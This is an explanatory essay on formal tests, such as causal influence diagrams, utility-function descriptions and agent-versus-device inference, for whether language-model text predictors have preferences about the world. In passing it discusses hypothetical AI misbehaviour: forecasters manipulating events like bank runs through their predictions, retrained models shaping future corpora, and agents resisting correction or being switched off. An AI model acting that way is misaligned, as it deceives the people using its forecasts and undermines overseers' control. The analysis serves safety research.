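# Formal tests of whether a text predictor has preferences about the world

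## Text predictors, causal graphs and the question of what is being tested

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as programs of this kind and then go through further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explain this sequence in *The Persona Selection Model*. They call a model that has had only the first, predictive stage of training a "base model". "Text predictor" is a looser name for any model that learned to give next-token probabilities.

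AI safety researchers disagree about whether a text predictor can have preferences about the world. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for a research group on causality and AI incentives, define an agent as a goal-directed system, one that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. They think agency matters because influence over the world helps with many goals, so an agent with the wrong goal might resist attempts to divert it, unlike an asteroid heading for earth. They list as an open question when a large language model might become an agent. Several formal theories offer tests for agency, but the results for text predictors conflict, partly because people apply the tests to different things under the same name.

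### Training on the next token

Training begins with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. A program feeds the network a document. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, using only the tokens that came before. A formula turns those probabilities into a penalty, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust the weights so that the document would have been a little more probable. The program then moves on to more text. The token the network has to predict is already in the file, and the network's output cannot change it.

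The penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. For example, if each word of "Mary had a little lamb" is one token, a model that starts from "Mary" might give probability 1/8 to "had", then 1/4 to "a", 1/2 to "little" and 0.8 to "lamb". Its losses are 3, 2, 1 and 0.32 bits, an average of 1.58 bits per token. A model that gave "lamb" only 0.1, with the other probabilities unchanged, would lose 3.32 bits on that word and average 2.33 bits per token. The probabilities given to other words affect the loss only by reducing the probability left for the right word.

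Log loss is a natural choice for training forecasters because a model minimizes its average loss only by stating the true frequencies. Suppose that in a collection of rhymes, "lamb" follows "Mary had a little" 70% of the time and "dog" follows the other 30%. A model that gives "lamb" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits on that word, compared with 1.10 bits at 0.9 and exactly 1 bit at 0.5. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the general definition that a scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with given beliefs always expects a higher score from reporting them than from reporting anything else. The logarithmic score, which is log loss with the sign reversed, meets that definition, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

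Once training ends, the developer freezes the weights. Training uses the predictions at every position of a document, while generation uses only the one at the final position (Sebastian Raschka, *next token prediction*). A routine outside the network draws a token from the predicted probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The text the network receives on a given run is its context. Because the weights don't change during a conversation, anything that looks like learning has to come through the context.

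A text predictor can do a surprising amount when given the right context. CSET's *the surprising power of next word prediction* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*, which a predictor has to answer a question to continue well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) goes much further, describing the varied methods of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text.

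Commercial assistants, however, are no longer pure predictors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights according to a score for what the model did, and that score need not depend on whether the output matches an existing document. A result about base models may therefore not apply to the assistant that a company builds from one.

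### The claim, and four things it could be about

The tests examine the claim that a system trained only to predict text has no preferences about the world. On this view, the system maps inputs to outputs and does not treat any state of affairs beyond that mapping as better or worse. The pseudonymous writer porby calls this property goal agnosticism in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, and defines it roughly as having no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a negligible chance of acting as a dangerous optimiser by default.

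This claim is only about the system that produces the text, not the characters it simulates. A base model given the record of a chess game between strong players can continue it with strong moves, and porby grants that the simulated player has something like preferences about the board. The claim would be false of a predictor that skewed its forecasts to make the world easier to forecast, even if every forecast looked reasonable.

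"The system", though, could mean any of four objects.

The *training process* consists of the documents, the loss formula and the algorithm that changes the weights. It runs for a limited time and moves the weights towards values that give a lower loss.

Training produces the *frozen network*, a fixed mathematical function from a context to a list of probabilities. Given the same context, it returns the same list (apart from rounding differences in the hardware), regardless of what has happened in the world since training ended.

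The *loop* joins the frozen network to the sampling routine and the growing text. In the loop, an output has consequences, because each sampled token becomes part of the context for every later run of the network. If the loop can also send messages or run programs, some of the consequences fall outside the text.

The *persona* is the character whose words and choices the text expresses. Marks and colleagues describe a story that a base version of Claude continued. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. In the model's continuation, David protects his own ambitions by writing a lukewarm reference. Readers must recognize David's motive to follow the plot, but his motive doesn't show whether the network has one. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to speak of David's goals but risky to speak of the network's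 in the same way. They leave open whether the network has some agency beyond the characters it writes.

The same definition of an agent can give opposite answers depending on what is counted as the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, the paper counts the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. Asking whether "the AI" is an agent therefore requires specifying whether the training process is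 included.

### Causal graphs and the mouse on the ice

Definitions like that one use causal graphs, which are sets of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph represents a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from the variables with arrows into it and some random noise. Intervening on a variable, usually written do(X = x), means replacing its function with a constant and leaving all the other functions unchanged.

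Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position afterwards (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The graph is a chain, D → X → U.

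Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the mouse chooses by tossing a coin. If we find it in the right-hand square, we can infer with 75% confidence that it meant to go there. If we put it in that square ourselves, which is do(X = right), we learn nothing about its choice, and the probability stays at 50%. The chance of cheese is 0.9 in both cases. Intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes, so experimenters can use interventions to find out which way the arrows in a causal graph point.

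The model so far doesn't represent choice. To add it, modellers sort the variables into types and call the result a causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard version. A chance variable has a fixed function, like X on the ice. A utility variable holds a number that the decision-maker is trying to make large. A decision variable has no function until the decision-maker picks one, which is called its policy or decision rule. Arrows into the decision show what information the rule may use. An optimal policy is any policy with the highest expected total utility. No arrow runs into D, so the mouse has to choose without seeing where the cheese is, though it may know the odds.

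The optimal mouse chooses right, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. More generally, right is the best choice when p and q are both above or both below one half, and left is best when one is above and the other below. For example, if the ice reverses most steps, the mouse should head away from the side where the cheese is more likely to be.

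Suppose somebody now moves the cheese, so that q falls to 0.1. If the mouse knows about the change before it settles on a rule, it goes left and keeps its 70% chance of getting the cheese. If the change comes after the mouse has settled, it still goes right, and its chance drops to 30%. Kenton and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. For a text predictor, the pre-policy counterpart is changing the documents and retraining the model, which lets the weights adapt, and the post-policy counterpart is changing the world after the weights are frozen.

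Labelling variables as decisions and utilities treats the system as having aims. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts this in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms in a footnote. A plain causal graph can express the physical stance, which predicts a thing from its mechanism, and an influence diagram can express the intentional stance, which predicts it as something with aims. Anyone who marks a language model's output as a decision and its log score as a utility has already taken the intentional stance towards it. The diagram can then show what such a decision-maker would have reason to do, but not that the model is one. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume their causal model without much justification, and they aim partly to replace that assumption with experiments.

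### A forecast that affects a bank

A small example serves to compare the tests. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to take their money out. In their version the chance of a run follows a curve. A straight line is easier to work with. Let the forecaster publish a probability q (no relation to the cheese), let depositors read it, and let the true chance of a run then be

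0.2 + 0.6q.

A run happens with probability 0.2 if the paper announces that it is impossible, and 0.8 if the paper announces that it is certain. A forecast of 0.3 produces a true chance of 0.38, and 0.9 produces 0.74. The forecaster receives a log score, which is the logarithm of the forecast q if the run happened and of 1 − q if it did not.

In an influence diagram of this case, the published forecast is a decision, the depositors' withdrawals and the run are chance variables, and the score is a utility. One arrow goes straight from the forecast to the score. A second path goes from the forecast to the withdrawals, then to the run, and then to the score. A weather forecast has only the first path, because it does not affect the rain. Most work on scoring rules assumes that the second path does not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative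 Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event.

Without that assumption, "the best forecast" is ambiguous. An honest forecast matches the forecaster's beliefs once they account for how depositors will react to its publication. A score-maximising forecast is whichever q has the highest expected score, given the depositors' reaction to it. The two may differ, and Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes the consequence as an incentive to manipulate the world through the prediction, even under a strictly proper rule.

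All four objects appear in the example. A training process may include cases where earlier forecasts changed what depositors did. A frozen network returns some q given a half-written article about the bank. In a loop, a figure printed in the opening paragraph becomes part of the context for the rest of the article, and it also reaches the depositors if somebody publishes the article. The columnist whose voice the article imitates may be a crank who wants the bank to fail. A forecast of 0.9 could come from any of these sources, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

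### Rewarded, optimal, actual

People arguing about text predictors often conflate three questions: what the training objective rewards, what an optimal system would do, and what the trained network does.

As its formula shows, log loss rewards the probability assigned to the token that came next in the training documents. It has no term for banks or anything else outside the file. A system trained on it could still have preferences about banks, because an objective can give an optimiser a reason to control a variable that the objective leaves out. For example, the mouse's utility has no term for standing in the right-hand square, but an optimal mouse still tries to get there because that is where the cheese probably is.

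Finding the optimal system is a mathematical problem, and the solution depends on how the modeller specifies it. For the bank, the modeller has to say whether the forecaster may count its own effect on depositors. Language models raise a further difficulty, because log loss constrains behaviour only on contexts that occur in the training text. If two predictors give identical predictions on every training document and one is optimal, so is the other, however much they differ on a prompt that never appeared there. Large networks typically have many settings of the weights that do equally well in training. There may therefore be no single answer to what the optimal predictor would do in precisely the unusual situations that worry people.

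Finding out what the trained network does takes experiments. A clockwork mouse that always rolls to the right gets the cheese 70% of the time, the same as the optimal mouse, so nobody watching the original set-up could tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues make the point with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

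Real networks are also not optimal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 of its base models, all tested on the same set of the company's own code, which was held out of training. Average log loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Later models did better on the same text, so the earlier ones were not optimal for it. The figures do not show how much further the loss could fall, since some of what people write is unpredictable for any model. Even a network with a very low average loss could make forecasts of bank runs that are far from optimal, or make them for reasons that have nothing to do with log loss, because such forecasts are a tiny share of all text and hardly affect the average.

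## Utility functions and the claim that a system has none over the world

The full definition of goal agnosticism in porby's 2023 *FAQ* has two conditions. First, randomly sampling the system's behaviour must have only a negligible chance of producing a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the outside world that people cannot correct. Second, it must be impossible to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and the system must be best described as an agent whose utility function rewards only the mapping from input to output.

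Porby's footnotes make both clauses stricter than they look. "Negligible" means something like the chance of guessing a passage of text from its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint designed to be infeasible to reverse. "Best described" means the utility function over the mapping is one of the simplest ways to describe the system. "Unconditional" has no footnote, but the examples make it clear enough that an unconditional preference is one the system has whatever prompt it receives. A model that plays to win when its prompt is a chess game can still qualify.

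The second clause is not enough by itself, because it allows dangerous systems that the first clause is meant to exclude. An example is a box containing two imaginary programs and a switch that selects one of them. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot outputs whatever leads to the worst outcome. The box as a whole has no unconditional preferences about the world, because what it pursues depends on the switch, so porby accepts that it is goal agnostic in a weak sense. The box is still dangerous, because one of its two settings runs DevilBot, which would probably not let anyone switch it back.

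In this picture, a language model is a switch, and the prompt sets its position. porby imagines 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about that many possible prompts of a little over 100 tokens.

### Where utility functions come from

The second clause relies on a theorem about preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in the 1940s. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, never changes which one it prefers. Then there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always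 prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She will be dry but encumbered if she takes it, and otherwise either wet or free and dry, depending on whether it rains. On a scale where "wet" has a utility of 0 and "free and dry" has a utility of 10, "encumbered and dry" has a utility of 6 if she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a gamble with a 60% chance of being free and dry and a 40% chance of getting wet. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, so she leaves it. If the chance rises to 50%, that expected utility falls to 5, so she takes it.

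### The triviality problem

The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so it is very easy to construct a utility function for any system. An outcome can be defined as the input the system received together with the output it gave. The utility is 1 if the output is the one this system gives for that input, and 0 otherwise. The system then always gets the highest possible utility.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to criticise the argument that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, and *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly supports his criticism. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which still maximises expected utility for some utility function. The construction also works for utility functions over the world.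 *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to all others.

This means that the second clause, taken literally, doesn't distinguish between systems. Its positive half is true of every system, because we can describe any system as caring only about its own mapping, and its negative half is true of none, because we can also describe any system as caring about the world. porby concedes the first point, that a utility function without terms for the world proves nothing because one exists for any agent. The definition therefore needs a rule for choosing among descriptions.

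### Restricting what the utility may depend on

One such rule limits what utility can depend on. Imagine a trader who pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. If her utility depends only on what she holds at the end, and more money is better, no utility function makes these trades optimal, because refusing them all would have left her with the apple and three more cents. If her utility can also depend on the trades themselves, she may value trading, and the same behaviour could be optimal. *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes the general point that coherence rules out some behaviour when only the final state has value, but if rewards can be chosen freely at earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards.

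The bank example shows how this rule applies to a forecaster. Suppose the utility depends only on whether a run happens. The chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.6q, which rises steadily with the published forecast q, so a forecaster that knows this should publish 1 if it wants a run and 0 if it wants to prevent one. Among utility functions of this kind, a forecast of 0.5 maximises only the one that values both outcomes equally, which every forecast maximises. This result is narrow, because a forecaster that cared about both accuracy and a run might publish something in between, and the test would miss a preference about house prices unless the analyst included them in the utility function. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a numerical measure, also depends on target variables that the analyst must name.

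The restriction also bears on whether pressure towards coherence would eventually give a predictor goals. A predictor that helps a bank in one context and harms it in another looks incoherent to someone who assumes that it cares about banks. porby replies that if the predictor's utility is over the mapping from inputs to outputs, it is already perfectly coherent and has no inconsistency to fix.

### Preferring short descriptions

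Under the other rule, all utility functions are still allowed, but short descriptions are favoured. According to the *Comment*, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot perfectly, and adding a model of the world and a utility function would only make it longer. A chess program's moves are usually much easier to predict by asking what would help it win than by working through its source code by hand. A reader objects beneath the essay that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and that this is no reason to fear laptops.

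Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs x and return outputs y. The device hypothesis is a weighted average of many direct rules from history to output. The agent hypothesis is a weighted average over utility functions, each paired with a policy that takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over ε allows for clumsy agents. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observed outputs, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

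P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The experiment used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 rules. An agent's goal could only be to reach a particular one of the four balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the path, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

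| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

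The straight path favours the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. The random path shows a weakness in the test. Treating each move as the roll of a fair four-sided die would score 138.6, where lower is better. Both hypotheses scored worse than that, and "device" won only because its score was slightly less bad. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. On that path, an agent hypothesis that allowed goals to change scored 30.3, against 64.5 for the device hypothesis. Without that allowance, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1 and the device hypothesis won. Whether to allow changing goals would also matter a great deal for a language model, which may continue a chess game in one context and a love letter in the next.

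Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which is similar to a text predictor, though they did not test a text predictor itself. The network reacts to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. By the same reasoning, a base model might well count as an agent whose goal is a good log score. That would not refute porby, whose definition allows an agent with a utility function over its outputs. Testing the claim that the model has no utility function over the world would require splitting the agent hypothesis into two, one with goals about the mapping from inputs to outputs and one with goals about the world, and seeing which better predicts the model's text.

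Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. The first is that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. Suppose the newspaper's AI can publish only 0.1 or 0.9 and has done so once. Its whole history is one bit long, and no account of its motives can be much shorter. This matters less for long texts, since each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits. The second, more serious objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent trying to stop the water. Testing the rock in a wider pipe would expose the mistake, but the formula doesn't require the observer to do so.

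Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device also depends on the observer's prior. If the device hypothesis includes every computable rule, with shorter rules given more weight, it includes an interpreter that can run any agent. The agent hypothesis can then be favoured by at most a fixed margin, which depends on the length of the interpreter's description. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit but may favour the agent hypothesis so strongly that every system looks like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such dependence is unavoidable because any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

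### What simplicity cannot recover

Preferences are also harder to infer from behaviour if we don't assume that the system is roughly competent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, biases included. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where the policy π is what the person would do in every situation. Even an observer who knows π cannot determine R, because any reward function fits when paired with a planner that outputs π whatever its input.

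Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such implausible planners. Suppose we explain an observed policy π by pairing a planner with a reward function. One such pair combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action gives the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Any pair that fits π contains enough information to generate π, and a few extra lines of code turn π into the greedy pair. The greedy pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length. An AI that publishes 0.9 as the probability of a bank run, when it could have published 0.1, may therefore want a run and be good at causing one, or want to avoid a run and be reliably bad at preventing it.

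The greedy pair is the same as porby's utility function over the mapping. By this measure of length, such a function is among the simplest descriptions of every system, including people, whom porby does not consider goal agnostic. Requiring it to be "one of the simplest" descriptions is therefore too weak a test for goal agnosticism. The negative half of the second clause has to exclude people, and applying it requires an assumption about which planners are plausible.

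The proof shows only that the silly pairs are close to the shortest. The further claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture. Behaviour can still be predicted under the theorem, since every pair that fits gives the same π. A network that "wants" bank runs but has a planner that ignores its wants acts in every context like one that wants nothing, so the difference doesn't matter for safety. Assumptions about the planner can also decide between pairs that fit equally well. *Agents and Devices* gets definite answers this way, by considering only agents whose policies aim at their goals.

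Examining a system's internals may also help identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand, calling Bob's bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging them by his confidence. Reading her code could show which explanation is right, provided that variables with names like "win probability" mean what they appear to mean.

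### Testing the two clauses

porby's reason for expecting predictors to satisfy the second clause is the variety of their training data. A network that imitates one chess player could share that player's preferences. Add a Go player, then thousands of other people and programs, and the preferences common to all of them shrink towards nothing. Suppose the data include antichess, a game in which players try to lose their pieces. If that aim leaks into predictions of ordinary chess, the predictions get worse and training corrects them. This is a good argument about preferences that raise the loss. It is much weaker for a tendency that costs nothing on the training text.

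Experiments can test the second clause for one named variable at a time. A network with an unconditional preference for bank runs should overestimate their probability in news reports, committee minutes and short stories alike. Finding such a bias, after ruling out ordinary error, would be strong evidence against goal agnosticism, while failing to find it would rule out the preference only for bank runs and for prompts like those tested. porby accepts that toy experiments cannot prove that future language models are goal agnostic, but says that evidence against it would be "a huge update".

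The first clause is a probability, so it has no value until someone specifies how to draw the prompts. Random strings of tokens, questions people send to a chatbot and instructions inside an automated trading system would give different probabilities. Sampling also cannot come close to verifying porby's standard. If a million prompts produce no dangerous optimiser, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is about three in a million. At a billion prompts a day, that bound would still allow 3,000 dangerous optimisers a day.

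People also choose their prompts, so the 10^500 positions of the switch offer little protection if a short paragraph is enough to select a dangerous one, for instance by calling up a persona with dangerous goals. porby notes that the definition doesn't require that a dangerous agent be hard to specify, and expects that somebody could build a system that meets the definition and is still extremely dangerous to use.

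## Incentives in the causal diagrams of training and of deployment

With a causal influence diagram, an analyst starts from a system's situation and asks which variables an ideal decision-maker in that situation would have reason to influence. A search for a utility function starts instead from what the system does. For a text predictor, the variables worth influencing depend on whether the diagram shows a training run, a finished network, or a company that keeps retraining its model on a changing internet.

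### Four incentive concepts

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for diagrams that contain one decision. A slightly larger version of the bank example illustrates all four. Before publishing a forecast, the forecaster now reads the bank's accounts and a horoscope. The accounts reflect the bank's finances, and both the finances and the forecast affect withdrawals. The rest of the diagram is unchanged.

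A variable has *value of information* if the decision-maker can get a higher expected utility by seeing it before deciding. In the graphical test, a variable passes if some path still carries information from it to a utility that the decision affects, once the decision and all the other observations are known. Such a path can run against the arrows, since wet ground is evidence of rain. It is blocked by a known variable in the middle of a chain or by a known common cause. Where two arrows on the path meet head to head, it is blocked unless the variable there, or something downstream of it, is known. The accounts pass the test by a path through the finances, the withdrawals and the run, but the horoscope fails it.

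There is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, a change in the variable would in some circumstances change the decision. The graph must contain a directed path from the decision to a utility, and another from the variable to something the decision-maker observes that passes the information test. The bank's finances qualify even though the forecaster never sees them directly, because changes in them show up in the accounts.

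A variable has *value of control* if the decision-maker could do better by also choosing how that variable behaves. The criterion is a directed path from the variable to a utility, after deleting arrows into the decision from useless observations such as the horoscope. A variable can have value of control even if the decision-maker has no way to control it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once.

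An *instrumental control incentive* covers only variables that the decision can affect. A graph allows one on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to a utility through X:

D → … → X → … → U.

Applied to the bank, the four criteria give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
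| Bank's finances | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Accounts | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Horoscope | No | No | No | No |
| Withdrawals | Too late to observe | No | Possible | Possible |
| Bank run | Too late to observe | No | Possible | Possible |

If the newspaper sealed the forecast in an envelope until the matter was settled, the arrow from forecast to withdrawals would disappear and every entry in the last column would be "no". The run would still have value of control, because a forecaster scores better when events are certain. So a pure forecaster can benefit from a more predictable world but have no incentive to make the world more predictable, because none of its outputs affect the world.

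### Why the path criterion works

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition of an instrumental control incentive by supposing that the decision-maker makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. U_{X_d} is the utility when the copy acting through X is changed to d and the other copy stays as it was. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation can arise in which some d makes the expected value of U_{X_d} differ from the expected value of U. In the bank example, the newspaper might enter 0.8 with the scorer but show depositors 0.2. The chance of a run would then be 0.32 instead of 0.68, which changes the expected score.

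The path criterion can be proved as follows. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, switching the copy of the decision that acts through X does not change X. If no directed path leads from X to a utility, X may change but the utility does not. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U, so there is no incentive. For the converse, suppose a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, and let the utility be the final value. Every optimal policy chooses 1, and sending 0 through X lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive in this model.

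The converse shows only that some model with this graph has the incentive. If depositors never read newspapers, for example, the arrow would represent no actual effect. So a missing path rules out the incentive for every model with that graph, but the presence of a path only makes the incentive possible. The criterion also doesn't measure strength, so a path that shifts one forecast in a billion counts the same as one that determines every forecast.

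### Pretraining on a fixed corpus

The diagram of pretraining has five variables: the world with its writers, the context, the next token, the predicted probabilities (the decision) and the log score (the utility). Arrows run from the world to the context and the next token, from the context to the next token and the prediction, and from the prediction and the next token to the score.

In the training diagram, the only arrow from the prediction goes to the score. There is therefore a control incentive on the score, as on any utility downstream of a decision, but not on anything in the outside world, including the writers, the bank and the text. The result is the same if we treat the weights as the decision, because they affect the score only through predictions. Earlier predictions don't affect later ones either, because the file supplies the next context regardless of what the model predicted.

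*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) has a diagram with the same shape. A randomly drawn automaton generates a dataset, the dataset determines a learned model, and the model's performance depends on both the model and the automaton. The paper uses this diagram to study how properties of a dataset affect learning, and marks no decisions or utilities in it. If we mark the learned model as a decision and performance as a utility, no directed path from the model to performance passes through the automaton or the dataset.

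A fixed corpus does not quite guarantee this verdict, because a developer can, without changing the training code, let the effects of a network's predictions influence whether it is kept. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training gives it no stake in what its predictions bring about. The objective, the update rule and the rule for selecting checkpoints (saved copies of the network from different stages of training) must not reward the predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. Under these restrictions, a developer may choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out parts of the corpus, but may not release two checkpoints and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that adds a causal path from the forecasts through the world to the choice of network.

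### A frozen network in use

In the causal diagram after training, the fixed weights and the prompt determine the predicted probabilities, and the text is sampled from these probabilities. The text affects readers, who may cause a bank run, and it becomes part of the context for the next token.

The deployment diagram has no utility node, because nothing computes log loss when a customer uses the model. It also has no decision node, because the function from context to probabilities is already fixed. No outside variable has a control incentive or any of the other three incentives, since all four require a utility.

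The network can still have a large effect on the bank without any incentive to do so, just as a stopped station clock can make people miss trains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a non-agentic AI's answers affect the world through its users' decisions, which would be concerning if the AI had goals of its own. For example, if its goal were to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions, making the world more predictable might be a good strategy.

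The diagram does not establish whether a trained network has such a goal. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that one might arise if a model trained entirely on historical data generalises to exploiting its influence once it is deployed somewhere it knows it can affect the outcome. To draw this possibility, the modeller would add a utility node for the accuracy of the published forecast, and the path through depositors would then appear. But that node would only represent the modeller's assumption that the network wants accuracy.

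Experiments are more useful here. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) separates auditing a fixed model from evaluating a training procedure. An auditor can compute causal effects directly, while an evaluator asks what holds for every optimal model. An auditor of a frozen forecaster could keep the prompt the same except for the sentence stating whether depositors will see the figure. An honest forecaster may well respond to that change too, so the auditor would have to check whether the response goes beyond what accuracy requires.

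### Retraining on text that earlier outputs influenced

Suppose a company trains a model, publishes its output, collects a new corpus and trains a second model. The variables are the first corpus, the first model's predictions, its published text, the second corpus, the second model's predictions, and a log score for each round. Each corpus affects the predictions and the score in its own round. One policy governs the predictions in both rounds, and the utility is the sum of the two scores.

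If the second corpus comes from an archive that closed before the first model's release, nothing published in the first round can affect the second score. The verdict is the same as for pretraining, with no control incentive on anything outside. Now add one arrow, from the first model's published text to the second corpus. A path appears:

first output → second corpus → second score.

There is now a control incentive on future training text and on anything through which the output affects that text. In the bank example, the single arrow might represent a chain in which the forecast alarms depositors, their withdrawals cause a run, and reporters write the articles that enter the next corpus. Depositors and the bank are then both on the path from the output to future training text. A policy that maximised the total could give up a little accuracy now to make later text easier to predict, for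 instance by filling the web with stock phrases.

The reversal also depends on the utility. If the first model's decision counts only towards the first score, the new arrow does not lead to that model's utility. Ordinary retraining works this way, since each run takes its corpus as given and the policy has no reason to change it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions influence the environment, which then generates the data for retraining. It also describes performative risk, a measure of performance that accounts for the model's effect on future data. Minimising performative risk does give the policy a reason to change the corpus, because the environment then lies on the path from the prediction to the score.

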